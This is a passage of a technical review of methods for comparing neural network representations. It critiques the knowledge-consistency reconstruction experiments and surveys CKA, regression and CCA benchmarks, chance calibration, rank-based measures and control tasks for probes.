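|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv4 | 82% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| AlexNet conv5 | 69% | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 81% | 7% | 12% | 12% |
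| VGG-16 conv5-3 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 20% |
| ResNet-34, last convolution | 19% | 4% | 78% | 28% |

In AlexNet, the nonlinear orders recovered more than half of the variance that the linear part left unexplained. They recovered 36% and 13% of it in the two VGG-16 layers, and under 5% in ResNet-34, where the linear part left by far the most variance unexplained.

These percentages are true shares of the variance only if the parts are uncorrelated, and in the earlier example of $|x|$ they were not. Liang and colleagues also report the residual's variance as a fraction of the layer's own variance: 0.086, 0.116, 0.124, 0.196 and 0.776. Dividing the residual's variance by the sum of the four parts' variances gives the same five numbers, to within rounding. If the denominators are the layers' measured variances, as the paper states, the correlations between the parts roughly cancel out and the percentages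 can be accepted. But such close agreement in all five layers is surprising, because nothing in the method forces the order-0 and order-1 parts to be uncorrelated. Perhaps the denominator was really the sum of the parts, in which case the numbers would match even if the parts were correlated.

The paper's definition of variance is also unusual because it subtracts a single average over all units and images, whereas R² subtracts each unit's own average. Under this definition, a layer with one unit stuck at 0 and another stuck at 10 has a variance of 25, although neither unit responds to the image. Reproducing constant differences like this counts as explaining variance, so a residual of 9% doesn't necessarily mean an R² of 0.91.

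The penalty on the nonlinear branches also favours a linear result. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it has little effect if the code sums the squared errors over all units, as the paper's formula does. If the code averages the errors instead, the penalty could greatly reduce how much of the target is attributed to orders 1 and 2.

AlexNet's $\lambda$ of 8 is 80 times VGG-16's, but whether its penalty was stronger depends on the scale of the activations in the loss. AlexNet's activations have a much larger total variance, about 129 in conv4 against 1.1 in VGG-16's conv5-3. If the loss used that scale, the penalty on AlexNet was no stronger relative to the variance. If it used activations rescaled to unit variance, as the paper describes, the penalty was much stronger. In either case, AlexNet's larger nonlinear share is not good evidence of a more nonlinear relation.

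It is also unclear which images were used to compute the variances. The instructions for the released code, *Knowledge Consistency*, by the GitHub user nexuslrf, are to fit the map to activations from all the training images. Neither the instructions nor the paper mentions computing the variances on new images. The map probably doesn't overfit severely, because a convolutional map reuses its weights at every position, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions supplies 196 examples per photograph. But the classifiers were also trained on these photographs, and two networks might agree more on photographs they were trained on than on new ones.

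### The odd result for ResNet-34

For four of the five layers, training the two networks on different photographs changed the residual by less than four percentage points. For ResNet-34, the residual fell from 77.6% to 27.5%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the high residual of the deeper networks to overfitting. A deep network can represent more complicated patterns and needs more data to learn them reliably, so networks with different starting weights may learn different things from few photographs. But if this were the explanation, networks trained on separate halves of the photographs should overfit more and differ more, whereas the residual fell.

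Later work by the same group makes the fall harder to explain. Ren and colleagues trained ResNets on different numbers of small photographs, then measured how much of a layer each network shared, up to a linear map, with two well-trained ResNets. Networks trained on more photographs always shared more.

The paper doesn't comment on the fall. Some of the reconstruction maps for ResNet-34 may have trained badly, which could affect the two figures differently because the 77.6% is an average over all pairs of networks and the 27.5% comes from one pair. Or the two half-data networks may have started from the same weights, which the paper doesn't rule out and which would make them more alike.

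These ResNets may also have been poor classifiers. In a separate experiment with the same bird photographs, ResNet-34s without pre-training (earlier training on a larger collection) classified only about 31% of the test photographs correctly. If the networks in the table were similarly inaccurate, we can infer little about well-trained ResNets from the 78% residual. It is weak evidence that depth makes networks diverge, and someone would need to repeat the measurement before anyone could rely on it much.

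### A weak network and a strong one

Liang and colleagues interpret the residual as a flaw in one of the networks. They compared an AlexNet that classified 57.0% of bird photographs correctly with a ResNet-34 that classified 73.1% correctly. They use "unreliable features" for the parts of AlexNet's activations that ResNet-34 could not predict, and AlexNet's "blind spots" for the parts of ResNet-34's activations that AlexNet could not predict. The first version of the paper, *Knowledge Isomorphism between Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019), showed these parts only as pictures. AlexNet's residual looked like noise, and AlexNet appeared to respond mostly to birds' heads and to miss patterns on the body. The published version adds a classification test for each claim.

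The blind-spot test starts with a reconstruction $g(x_A)$ of ResNet-34's layer $x_B$ from AlexNet's layer $x_A$. Liang and colleagues added the residual $x^\Delta$ to the reconstruction and trained a new classifier with the same design as AlexNet's later layers on the result. Accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher than with AlexNet's own activations, and they concluded that the residual contains knowledge that AlexNet lacks.

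But the residual is by definition whatever the reconstruction misses, so

$$g(x_A) + x^\Delta = g(x_A) + \big(x_B - g(x_A)\big) = x_B.$$

The new classifier therefore used only ResNet-34's activations. The gain equals the accuracy gap between the two networks ($73.09 - 56.97 = 16.12$). Any other map, including one that always outputs zero, would have given the classifier the same input. The experiment confirms that ResNet-34's layer is better for classifying birds than AlexNet's, which the accuracies had already shown, but it provides no information about the residual. A more useful test would train one classifier on $g(x_A)$ and another on $x_B$, because the difference in accuracy would measure how much the residual contributes.

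To study unreliable features, Liang and colleagues reconstructed the activations of an AlexNet layer from those of a ResNet-34 layer. They then trained one classifier on the reconstruction and another on AlexNet's original activations. The first reached 65.6% accuracy and the second 60.3%. This shows that the part of AlexNet's activations that ResNet-34 couldn't predict lowered accuracy overall in this experiment.

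It doesn't show that this part is noise, because the reconstruction is a function of ResNet-34's activations. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies a photograph of a tern as a gull. Its activations probably resemble those it produces for gulls. ResNet-34's activations correctly distinguish the tern from a gull, so the map outputs activations close to those AlexNet usually produces for terns. The new classifier then gets the photograph right, but the correction comes from ResNet-34, the stronger network, and isn't available to anyone who has only AlexNet.

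### Refining a layer with an equally good network

A fairer test uses two networks of the same design and similar accuracy. Liang and colleagues trained such pairs on the bird photographs from different starting weights, reconstructed a layer of network B from network A, and trained B's later layers further on the reconstruction. They did this with the order-0 part alone, then with order 1 added, then with order 2. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

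| Layer | Original networks A and B | Order 0 | Orders 0–1 | Orders 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 43.15 and 42.89 | 45.15 | 44.98 | 45.06 |
| VGG-16 conv5-2 | 43.15 and 42.89 | 44.48 | 44.22 | 44.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.74 and 35.00 | 38.16 | 38.45 | 38.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05 and 30.46 | 31.49 | 31.76 | 31.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.98 and 31.15 | 30.40 | 31.77 | 31.84 |

In four of the five rows, accuracy with the linear part alone is within half a point of the best result. Adding order 1 helps noticeably only in ResNet-50, by 1.4 points, and adding order 2 never changes accuracy by more than about 0.2. The paper gives one figure per cell and no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may well be due to chance. The accuracies are better evidence than the variances that the linear part is important, because they don't depend on how a share of variance is defined.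 The penalty could still have kept useful content out of the nonlinear branches.

The gains over the original networks are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection that the map simply adds layers to the network. They froze the map before training the classifier and, for a fair comparison, trained the later layers of the original networks further. They also point out that the map uses no labels.

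Still, the map learns to reproduce activations that network B learned from the labels. The refined version therefore draws on two trained networks, while each baseline draws on only one. Combining two networks often improves accuracy, whether or not the part they disagree on is noise.

Ren and colleagues replaced a layer of a ResNet with the output of one of their copying networks, which had seven nonlinear layers. Accuracy rose although no second classifier was involved, which suggests that such gains may not require agreement between classifiers. The copy leaves out whatever a fairly shallow network fails to reproduce, so some of the gain that Liang and colleagues found may come from smoothing the activations in a similar way.

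Gains were largest when the networks had learned a broad task and the new task was narrower. In one case, both networks had learned all 20 Pascal VOC classes, and the new task was distinguishing six kinds of animal. Using the reconstruction raised accuracy from 51.6% to 59.4% for VGG-16's conv4-3 and from 37.7% to 53.5% for ResNet-18. For networks trained on birds and dogs together, the gain over the better original network was 0.7 to 6 percentage points on birds and 1 to 2 on dogs.

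Liang and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced overfitting, because the residual they removed holds features for the other classes, such as vehicles. But both networks had learned the other classes, so they may well share features for vehicles, and the map could carry these across rather than leave them in the residual. The choice of photographs could also explain the gains. In the bird case, for example, the map was fitted only to birds, which would tune it to differences among birds. Fitting the same map to photographs of all the classes could test this. The results also combine orders 0 to 2, so they don't show whether the nonlinear layers helped.

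### Compression and distillation

Liang and colleagues also used the method in two other ways, considering only the size of the residual in both. They compressed a VGG-16 by removing weights and storing the rest at lower precision, then reconstructed the original network's activations from the compressed network's. The less variance the residual had, the more accurate the compressed network was. When compression removed 93.3% of the parameters, the lost part of the activations looked like trivial features and noise.

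This fits with Ren and colleagues' finding that compressing a ResNet with the same technique changed neither how the layer's content was distributed over orders nor how much of it was shared with other networks. The residual may be a reasonable measure of damage from compression, though accuracy is a more direct one when labels are available.

Liang and colleagues also used reconstruction to study born-again networks, a form of repeated distillation. Each new network has the same design as the last and learns from both the labels and the previous network's outputs. Accuracy often rises over the generations. They trained four further generations of a VGG-16 and tried to reconstruct the newest network's activations from those of each earlier one. The residual shrank from the first generation to the fourth, which they interpret as knowledge growing richer.

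A simpler explanation is that each network after the first learned to imitate the one just before it, so networks closer in the chain should predict each other better even if no generation learned anything new. Reconstructing the first network's activations from those of each later network would help separate the two explanations. If similarity simply fades along the chain, the residual should grow with distance in this direction too. If later networks instead keep the old knowledge and add to it, they should all predict the first network well.

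### Comparisons that are missing

The paper cites the work on CCA and CKA but computes neither score for its networks. It is therefore unknown whether the ResNet-34 layers with the 78% residual would also be dissimilar by those measures, or whether the method ranks the five layers differently from an ordinary linear regression. Liang and colleagues also did not fit separate maps with zero, one and two nonlinear layers, which would have avoided the problem of correlated parts.

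The experiments also didn't include networks with random, untrained weights. Without that baseline, the 82% for AlexNet's conv4 is hard to evaluate. Some of it must come from both networks receiving the same photographs, and a map fitted from an untrained AlexNet would show how much.

### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. The main direct follow-up is by Ren and colleagues. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) lists layer reconstruction among more than ten ways to compare representations, and warns that these methods often disagree about how similar two layers are.

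The group has since tried a different definition of knowledge. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) cite the 2019 method as one way to extract shared knowledge, but argue that earlier studies could not measure exactly how much knowledge each layer gains or loses. They fit a linear classifier to each layer and look for "interactions", combinations of image patches that jointly affect the classifier's score. For example, the eye, nose and mouth of a dog might raise the score for "dog" only when all three are visible.

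About 46 interactions per image had a substantial effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Different networks shared interactions among a few patches more often than interactions among many. This resembles the earlier finding that what networks share is mostly simple, but it uses a different measure of simplicity, and the method doesn't predict one network's activations from another's.

The closest modern test comes from neuroscience. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of map relates two brains, starting with artificial networks as stand-ins for animals. They trained AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks learned without labels through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image.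 They replaced ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is smooth and always positive, and then added random noise to imitate neurons.

They fitted linear maps on 80% of 10,000 photographs and computed R² on the rest, whereas Liang and colleagues do not state how they held out data. As with ReLU, the activations of two networks were close to linearly related before the softplus but less so after it, especially in the intermediate layers. This weaker linear relation could have meant that the networks had learned different things, or that only a complicated map could relate them.

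Thobani and colleagues tested a much simpler explanation, that the nonlinearity comes from the softplus applied to each unit. Softplus always increases with its input, so it can be inverted. Their map inverts the softplus on the source activations, applies a fitted linear map, and applies softplus again to predict the target. It predicted the activations much better than a linear map alone. A general seven-layer nonlinear network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better than this map, so nearly all of the nonlinear relation they could find came from softplus and its inverse acting on each unit separately.

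Their networks are small, and ReLU would complicate the method because it irreversibly sets negative values to zero. Even so, the result may explain why the nonlinear orders were so small in the 2019 experiments. Liang and colleagues name their layers after convolutions, which suggests but does not establish that they recorded activations before the ReLU. If so, they compared the networks at the point where the relation between them is closest to linear.

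## Tests in which the right answer is known

Liang and colleagues could not predict 78% of the variance in one ResNet-34's activations from another's, and they could not tell whether the networks differed or the map had trained badly. To test a measure, researchers need pairs of networks about which they already know something, such as which layers correspond. They have tested regression, CCA and CKA in this way, but they seem not to have tested maps with nonlinear layers.

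### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 photographs, starting each from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. Each network has nine layers, not counting the output layer, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

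They repeated the test with ten transformer encoders that translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so a random guess is correct 8% of the time. They recorded activations at four points within every sublayer. The table shows the percentage of correct matches, and for the transformers it gives the range across the four recording points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
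|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 88–95 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 | 85–91 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87–96 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 37–84 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 74–96 |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1 | 89–98 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA made about six errors in 810 comparisons. PWCCA's accuracy was exactly what always choosing the same layer would give. The version of CCA that averages the correlations without squaring them was right 1.4% of the time, which is far worse than guessing and suggests a systematic bias.

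The likely cause is layer width, which falls from about 16,000 units in the first layers of these networks to 64 in the last one before the output. Kornblith and colleagues computed the scores on the same 50,000 training photographs that they used for fitting. With $p$ source units and $n$ inputs, a linear map fitted and scored on the same data explains about $p/n$ of the variance in pure noise, which is about a third for the widest layers and 0.1% for the narrowest. CCA has the same problem, so both measures give wide layers higher scores whether or not the layers correspond.

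The transformer results fit this explanation. All the sublayers have the same width, so none has an advantage, and CCA beats linear CKA at three of the four recording points. The convolutional result therefore shows only that CCA matches layers badly when they differ in width and the widest have many units relative to the number of inputs.

### Is the test fair to regression?

The test assumes that the layer in the same position is the right answer. That is reasonable for finding corresponding layers, but linear prediction measures whether one layer can be computed linearly from another. Suppose two networks both have an early layer $(x, y)$ and a later layer $(x, 10y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and have variance 1. Each of these four layers is a linear function of any other, so regression gives a tie at an R² of 1 and picks the matching layer half the time. CKA is 1 for layers in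 the same position and 0.71 for the others, so it always picks the matching layer. The test counts regression's other picks as errors, even though those layers do predict each other perfectly.

Something similar probably happens in the transformers. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream but leaves most of the stream unchanged. Regression correctly matches only 37% of sublayers when activations are recorded just after this addition, against 76–84% at the other three recording points. CCA still matches 95% there, probably because it gives full weight to the weak directions that each sublayer changes. Regression's low accuracy therefore probably means that neighbouring residual streams predict each other well.

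The 45% for the convolutional networks is harder to interpret, because it reflects both real predictability between neighbouring layers and the advantage of wide layers. Scoring the maps on held-out photographs would remove the second effect.

Kornblith and colleagues also checked CKA in a way that doesn't depend on matching positions. In a network eight times as deep as their standard one, more than half the layers were very similar to the last by CKA. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point, so the later layers were adding little.

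### Identifying a network's design

Neuroscientists use regression and CKA to judge which artificial network most resembles the visual cortex. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with a known artificial network. They used six designs: the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18; CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections; a vision transformer; and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each design was the target in turn, and a measure passed if the source network with the same design as the target scored highest.

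The score for regression was the median correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images, with maps fitted on images of synthetic objects. The right design had the higher median for most target layers, but a wrong design did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S scored higher than ResNet18 when the target was ResNet18, which would lead a neuroscientist to infer recurrent connections that the target doesn't have.

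CKA picked the right design for every target, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high. It lost its advantage over regression on the broader question of whether a target uses convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding any network with the same design as the target. The difference between the two classes was not significant with CKA at 15 target layers and with regression at 10.

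As with layer matching, the known fact differs slightly from what regression measures. Han and colleagues knew each target's design, but not how its activations were related to those of the other networks. If ResNet18 and CORnet-S learn nearly the same features from the same photographs, a high R² between them is correct, but it is a mistake to infer the target's design from it.

### A benchmark with six tests

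In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of the tests use the networks' outputs as the standard. The more two networks differ in accuracy, or in their individual predictions, the less similar their last hidden layers should be.

In three other tests, the researchers control the training. In one, they train groups of networks on labels that are correct, partly random or entirely random, and a good measure should show more similarity within a group than between groups. In another, they add artificial features to the training data that reveal the label with varying reliability. In the third, they vary how much the training data are altered to make networks robust. The remaining test compares layers within one network, which should be less similar the further apart they are.

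The rankings depend heavily on the networks and data. In the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the measure that best tracks differences in output probabilities on average counts how many nearest neighbours an input has in common across the two networks. Its rank varies between 1 and 18 across individual networks and datasets.

Outputs are also an imperfect standard, since networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden layers, as Braun and colleagues showed. The tests with controlled training avoid this problem, but they only establish which pairs should be more similar, not whether an R² of 0.6 is accurate or should have been 0.8.

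### When CKA is too low

CKA can be low for layers that predict each other perfectly. Besides unequal scaling, *Contravariance Theory* lists duplicated and redundant features as causes. Suppose two layers share 100 independent features of equal variance, and one of the layers has 100 copies of one feature. R² is 1 in both directions, but CKA is 0.20, because the copied feature dominates one layer's table of similarities. Yamins and Nayebi prove that layers with an exact linear relation have a CKA of 1 once these differences in scaling, duplication and redundancy are removed.

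Irrelevant activity has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives what happens to CKA when two networks have the same signal but one also has strong noise spread over many dimensions. If the signal has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, which is about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. If the noise lies in separate directions from the signal, a linear map from the noisy network to the other can discard it and still reach an R² of 1.

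### When CKA is too high

The opposite error occurs when layers are wide and inputs are few. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two unrelated layers with $d$ uncorrelated units of equal variance, the expected sum of squared covariances over $n$ inputs is $d^2/(n-1)$, not zero. Dividing by the size of each layer's own covariances gives a CKA of roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The CKA score of two unrelated networks is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. CKA compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In a very wide layer of this kind, different inputs have nearly perpendicular activations, so the largest entries by far are each input's similarity to itself. Those entries lie on the diagonal of both tables, so the tables match even if the networks have nothing in common.

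This baseline makes real similarity hard to detect. If the true CKA is 0.25, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 0.63 when $d = n$ and 0.92 when $d = 8n$, where unrelated layers score 0.89. The effect is smaller in most trained networks because a few strong directions account for much of their variance.

This inflation complicates one of Han and colleagues' conclusions. They found that photographs and synthetic objects distinguished network designs better than images of texture and noise, and recommended using more natural images. But they had only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other type, and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. With so few images, CKA may have been high for every source regardless of what the images showed.

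Using more inputs helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth needed 30,000. Another remedy is the debiased estimator, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects for the omission. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe recommend it in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

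### Calibrating scores against chance

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one network's activations, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score. After at least 200 shuffles, they take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

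for a measure whose maximum is 1. A CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.6 or more.

When researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, that score tends to rise by chance with the number of pairs, so deeper networks look more similar. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't solve this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all the layers at once, record the highest score, and compare the real highest score with those from the shuffles.

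In tests on random matrices with no relation to each other, raw CKA rose with width, and the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated scores stayed near zero. The calibrated scores detected a shared signal when one was added.

In another test, two unrelated random networks received the same inputs. Raw CKA again rose with width and calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which Gröger and colleagues count as a success. But zero isn't obviously the right answer. If both networks are random linear maps at least as wide as the input, each layer's activations normally determine the input, so a linear map can exactly predict either layer from the other.

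They then reexamined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The mutual nearest neighbours measure is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks.

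| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration left every pair more similar than chance but removed much of the evidence that similarity grows with capability, at least when similarity is measured with CKA. How much of that evidence remains is uncertain, because linear CKA gives 0.45 and debiased CKA gives −0.01, although both estimate the same quantity.

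The trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether a linear map could predict one network's activations from another's, because both linear and nonlinear maps can preserve many neighbours while changing the distances.

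Held-out R² needs less calibration for width. When Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the rows, their average R² was below zero. But choosing the best of many layers inflates R² too, and Han and colleagues reported the best source layer for each target layer.

### A rank-based measure for curved representations

Shared neighbours can reveal relations that linear measures miss. Suppose the source is a position on a line, and the target is the corresponding point when the line is wound five times around a circle. The best linear map explains about 1% of the target's variance, and linear CKA is about 0.02. But points close together on the line are always close together on the circle, although neighbours on the circle can be far apart on the line if they come from different turns.

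Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, reject CKA and SVCCA, arguing that these measures capture linear correspondences and are unsuitable for representations that lie on highly curved surfaces. They instead find each input's nearest neighbour in network A, then rank that neighbour by its distance from the input in network B. The ranks are mostly low if A is informative about B, and all ranks are equally likely if it is not.

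To turn this into a score, they sort the $N$ ranks into about $M=\sqrt N$ equal bins and compute

$$\text{CCE}(A\to B) \approx \sum_i p_i\log(Mp_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ranks in bin $i$. CCE stands for conditional copula entropy. It is 0 when the ranks are evenly spread and $\log M$ when they all fall in one bin. Like regression, it can differ between the two directions.

Umar and Laio checked the measure against an exact answer. They trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate noisy datasets from the same source. Each network has one output, and its hidden layer effectively carries a single direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two networks' directions, then

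$$\text{CCE} = -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2.$$

With $\alpha$ training examples per input dimension, $\alpha > 1$, and a signal-to-noise ratio $S$, their theory gives

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

For $S=5$ and $\alpha=2$, $\rho$ is 0.83 and CCE is 0.25. At $\alpha=1.1$, $\rho$ falls to 0.33 and CCE falls almost to zero. Simulations with 200 input dimensions agreed with the theory.

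The dip near $\alpha=1$ occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. Two networks then fit different noise and learn different hidden layers. ReLU networks and small CIFAR-10 classifiers were also least aligned near this threshold, and noisier training data reduced alignment throughout. A low score between two networks can therefore come from scarce or noisy training data, even if the measure works perfectly.

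Umar and Laio also found that networks could have the same error on new data but different degrees of alignment. This is another reason to be cautious about benchmarks that use accuracy as the standard for similarity.

The exact check is valuable, but it covers only a linear relation between single directions, which CKA and regression could also handle. Umar and Laio did not compare the measures on curved representations with a known relation. CCE also changes when a linear map stretches some directions more than others, because stretching changes which inputs are neighbours. CCE can therefore be low when R² is 1, and doesn't measure how complicated a map between the networks would have to be.

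### A test for nonlinear maps

The 24 measures in *ReSi* include linear regression but not nonlinear regression or a count of layers. No published test with a known right answer appears to cover those two. The closest is an experiment in which Ren and colleagues copied random networks of known depth, but they counted layers from the input image and did not predict one network from another.

Layer matching would be a poor test because its score should fall as the map gets better at prediction. In a plain ReLU network, one nonlinear layer is enough to compute each layer from the one before. A map with more layers should therefore predict neighbouring layers better, making it less accurate at matching layers by position.

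Pairs of layers from one trained network have a known upper limit on the order. In a plain network, for example, layer 7 is computed from layer 4 by exactly three nonlinear layers of known width. Researchers could mix layer 4's units with a random invertible matrix, so that it resembles a layer from another network, and try to predict layer 7 from the result. The map's first linear layer can undo the mixing, so a map with three nonlinear layers of the right widths can reach an R² of 1. If it falls short on held-out inputs, the cause is the training or the amount of data, not the relation between the layers.

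The true order could still be lower than three in practice, because ReLU layers are partly linear. If a unit's input is normally distributed, a linear map explains 73% of the variance in its ReLU output. The test should therefore report how much each additional layer improves on the linear map, and repeat the measurement at several widths.

The target should also contain information that the source lacks. If researchers add independent noise to the target until the noise makes up 20% of its variance, no map can exceed an R² of 0.8 on new inputs, except by chance. A sound method would approach 0.8 by the third nonlinear layer and then stop improving. If R² stopped at 0.6 instead, the method would have left a quarter of the predictable variance in the residual, and researchers would know not to interpret that part as a difference between the networks.

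## Probes, and controls for what the fitted map learns by itself

Nonlinear maps between networks raise a problem that researchers who train probes have long faced. When a large probe predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations, the label may have been easy to decode from those activations, or the probe may have learned to compute it. Most of the controls devised for probes also work, with some changes, when the target is another network's activations.

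### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a frozen network to follow how its representations change with depth. For a layer with activations $h$, such a probe gives the labels the probabilities

$$p(t\mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh)_t,$$

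where $W$ has one row of weights for each label $t$. Training changes only $W$.

*Pareto Probing* quotes an argument for keeping probes linear, which is that a classifier's task is to end in a representation that a linear classifier can easily use. A linear probe then measures how much of that task the network has completed by a given layer. The argument is weaker for a property that the network was never trained to output. Training does not require a language model to make parts of speech linearly readable in its middle layers, so a linear probe can fail there even if the layer holds the information.

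A linear map between networks has the same form as a linear probe, with weights for each target unit instead of each label. But researchers have to choose a probe's labels, so the probe misses anything they didn't label. It also tests only a small part of the layer's activation space. With 45 parts of speech, the probabilities depend on at most 44 directions, so in a layer of 1,024 units at least 980 dimensions have no effect on the probe's predictions.

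Two networks can therefore do similarly well on the same probe with very different representations. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, compared four networks that model crystals. At the final layers, the transformer ORB v2 had a CKA below 0.4 with each of the other three, but its probe scores on some properties were comparable to those of one of them, MACE.

### Random labels

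Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence, for 45 part-of-speech tags in English text. They then made a control task from the same text by giving each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

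Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, which do not depend on context.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
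| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so that probe's high accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorized, getting 71% of the random tags right. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

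Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the larger probe found separate signals for a final "s" and a proper name in the activations and combined them itself.

Nonlinear probes did have an advantage on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the nearest thing to a linear probe for pairs of words). But the probe with one hidden layer was more accurate still on the control task, at 93.0%. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the probe with one hidden layer no longer beat the bilinear probe, but one with two hidden layers still did, by 92.8% to 91.0%. They conclude that some of ELMo's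 information about syntax is probably not available to a bilinear function.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is easier to read from the first layer and is a strong clue to part of speech, so the probe may have been more accurate there because it could use word identity, not because the layer represents parts of speech better.

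### Random targets for activations

Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they have well-known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving a word the same tag in every context removes the ambiguity of real language, which may make the control relatively trivial. If the control is easier than the real task, it is a poor measure of how much of the real task a probe could learn by itself.

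A more serious objection is that accuracy on random labels also depends on the representation being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a higher figure for an untrained network (75.7%) than for ELMo's two layers (71.2% and 65.2%). The two papers may differ because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Either way, low selectivity can come from a representation that makes words easy to recognize, as well as from an overpowered probe.

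The simplest control for activations is to shuffle the target's rows, as Armstrong and colleagues did. On new inputs, no map, however large, should do better than predicting the average of the shuffled rows. This control reveals scoring mistakes but can't measure the map's capacity. Hewitt and Liang's control can measure capacity because words recur, so a probe that memorized a word's tag in training also predicts it correctly in a new sentence.

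An image version could use classes instead of words. Researchers would pair each cat photograph in the source with a random bus photograph in the target, each bus with a random teapot, and so on. Suppose differences between class averages account for 60% of the target's variance, and each class forms a tight cluster in the source. If the source's class averages are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any other set of averages, so it can score about 0.6 on this control. An R² of 0.7 on correctly paired images would then be only 0.1 higher than a map can achieve from class identity alone.

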